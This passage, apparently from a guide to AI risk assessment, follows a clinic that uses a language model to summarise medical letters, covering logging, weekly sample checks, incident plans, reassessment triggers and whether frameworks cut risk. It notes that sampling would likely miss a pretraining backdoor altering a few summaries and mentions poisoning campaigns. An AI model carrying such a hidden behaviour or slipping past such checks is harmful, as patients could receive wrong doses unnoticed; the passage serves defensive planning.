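The clinic could reduce the risk further by using the model less. It could show the full letter, without a summary, whenever the letter names a drug on a list. A short program can check for these names without the model, although it would miss misspelt ones. In the clinic's test, this rule would have avoided three of the four serious errors. If 60 per cent of letters name a listed drug, the clinic would also lose 60 per cent of the summaries.

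The clinic adopts the rule. It accepts the residual risk for the remaining letters and records the range beside it. The medical director signs the decision because the harm would be medical.

### Monitoring and incidents

Microsoft wants teams to log prompts and their context, and to be able to trace each action to the input that caused it. ETSI requires system operators to log system and user actions. For every summary, the clinic stores the original letter, the instructions given to the model, the model's version and the reply, and it treats this log as another sensitive archive. Without the log, a doctor who found a wrong dose six months later could not tell whether the error came from the model, the instructions or the letter.

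A nurse also compares 50 summaries a week with their letters. At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, she should find one serious error about every five weeks. If the rate rose to 4 per cent, she would find two a week and the clinic would soon notice, but a rise to 0.8 per cent would take most of a year to detect. She would almost certainly miss a backdoor that altered a handful of summaries a year.

The joint guide's rule of thumb is that a slow decline in performance is more likely to be data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from the training data, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This suits a system that keeps learning from new data, but the clinic's hosted model has fixed weights between updates, so an abrupt change probably means that the supplier has updated it. A backdoor from pretraining would cause no change, since it would have been there from the first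 day.

The clinic also decides in advance what to do when it finds a fault. The developers can switch off summaries or bookings separately, and staff can read the letters and use the telephone instead. Official advice is still at an early stage. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That part would matter for the clinic because a system can produce a harmful summary even if nobody has attacked it.

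### When to reassess

Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may bring risks that are "unknowable ahead of time". ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and that they help customers prepare with preview access and numbered versions. The clinic asks for both in its contract. It also sets its own triggers:

| Event | What the clinic does |
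|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Repeats the tests before switching, or suspends summaries if the switch has already happened |
| The developers add a tool, a data source or a permission | Redraws the diagram and checks the "never do" boundaries |
| The supplier changes its policy on training with customers' text | Reviews the contract and the risk of leaks |
| Somebody reports a poisoning campaign with dates or websites | Asks the supplier to search its crawl records |
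| Researchers plant a subtle, harmful behaviour in a large model | Revises the third estimate in the register |
| An outside auditor publishes findings on the model | Checks what access the auditor had, then updates the register |
| A year passes with none of these | Reviews the whole assessment |

Following the first trigger properly would take doctors about 300 hours per version. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that an update had doubled the error rate from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, they would need to check about 6,000 summaries from each version, at three minutes each. With 1,000 summaries, they could expect to notice only a roughly fourfold rise. The clinic settles for the smaller test and records what it could miss.

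### Do frameworks reduce risk or only produce paperwork?

Critics can fairly object that such guidance produces documents without any evidence of lower risk. As the trials of assessment methods made clear, no study has shown that organisations with better assessments later have fewer AI incidents. Organisations can also meet some of the provisions on paper without reducing risk. For example, ETSI lists having no other supplier as a possible reason for choosing a poorly documented model. The clinic could write that reason down in a minute without learning anything more about the model. The certificate about *known* compromised data has the same weakness.

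But that sentence alone does not satisfy the ETSI provision, which also requires protections and a risk assessment. The clinic's own figures show that the risk of unauthorised bookings fell because developers changed the code and the database permissions. The list of threats prompted those changes but gave no protection by itself. For summaries, the assessment led the clinic to use the model on fewer letters, which it might not have done if it had relied on the supplier's benchmark scores.

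Some records don't reduce risk at first but become valuable later. A log of crawled addresses is useless until somebody reports a poisoned website, and then it may save weeks of searching. The clinic can test the rest of its paperwork by writing beside each document the decision it could change. The register of unknowns passes because an answer from the supplier could allow the clinic to resume summaries for letters about drugs. A supplier's certificate fails if nobody at the clinic would act on it regardless of its contents, and the time would be better spent reading another fifty letters.
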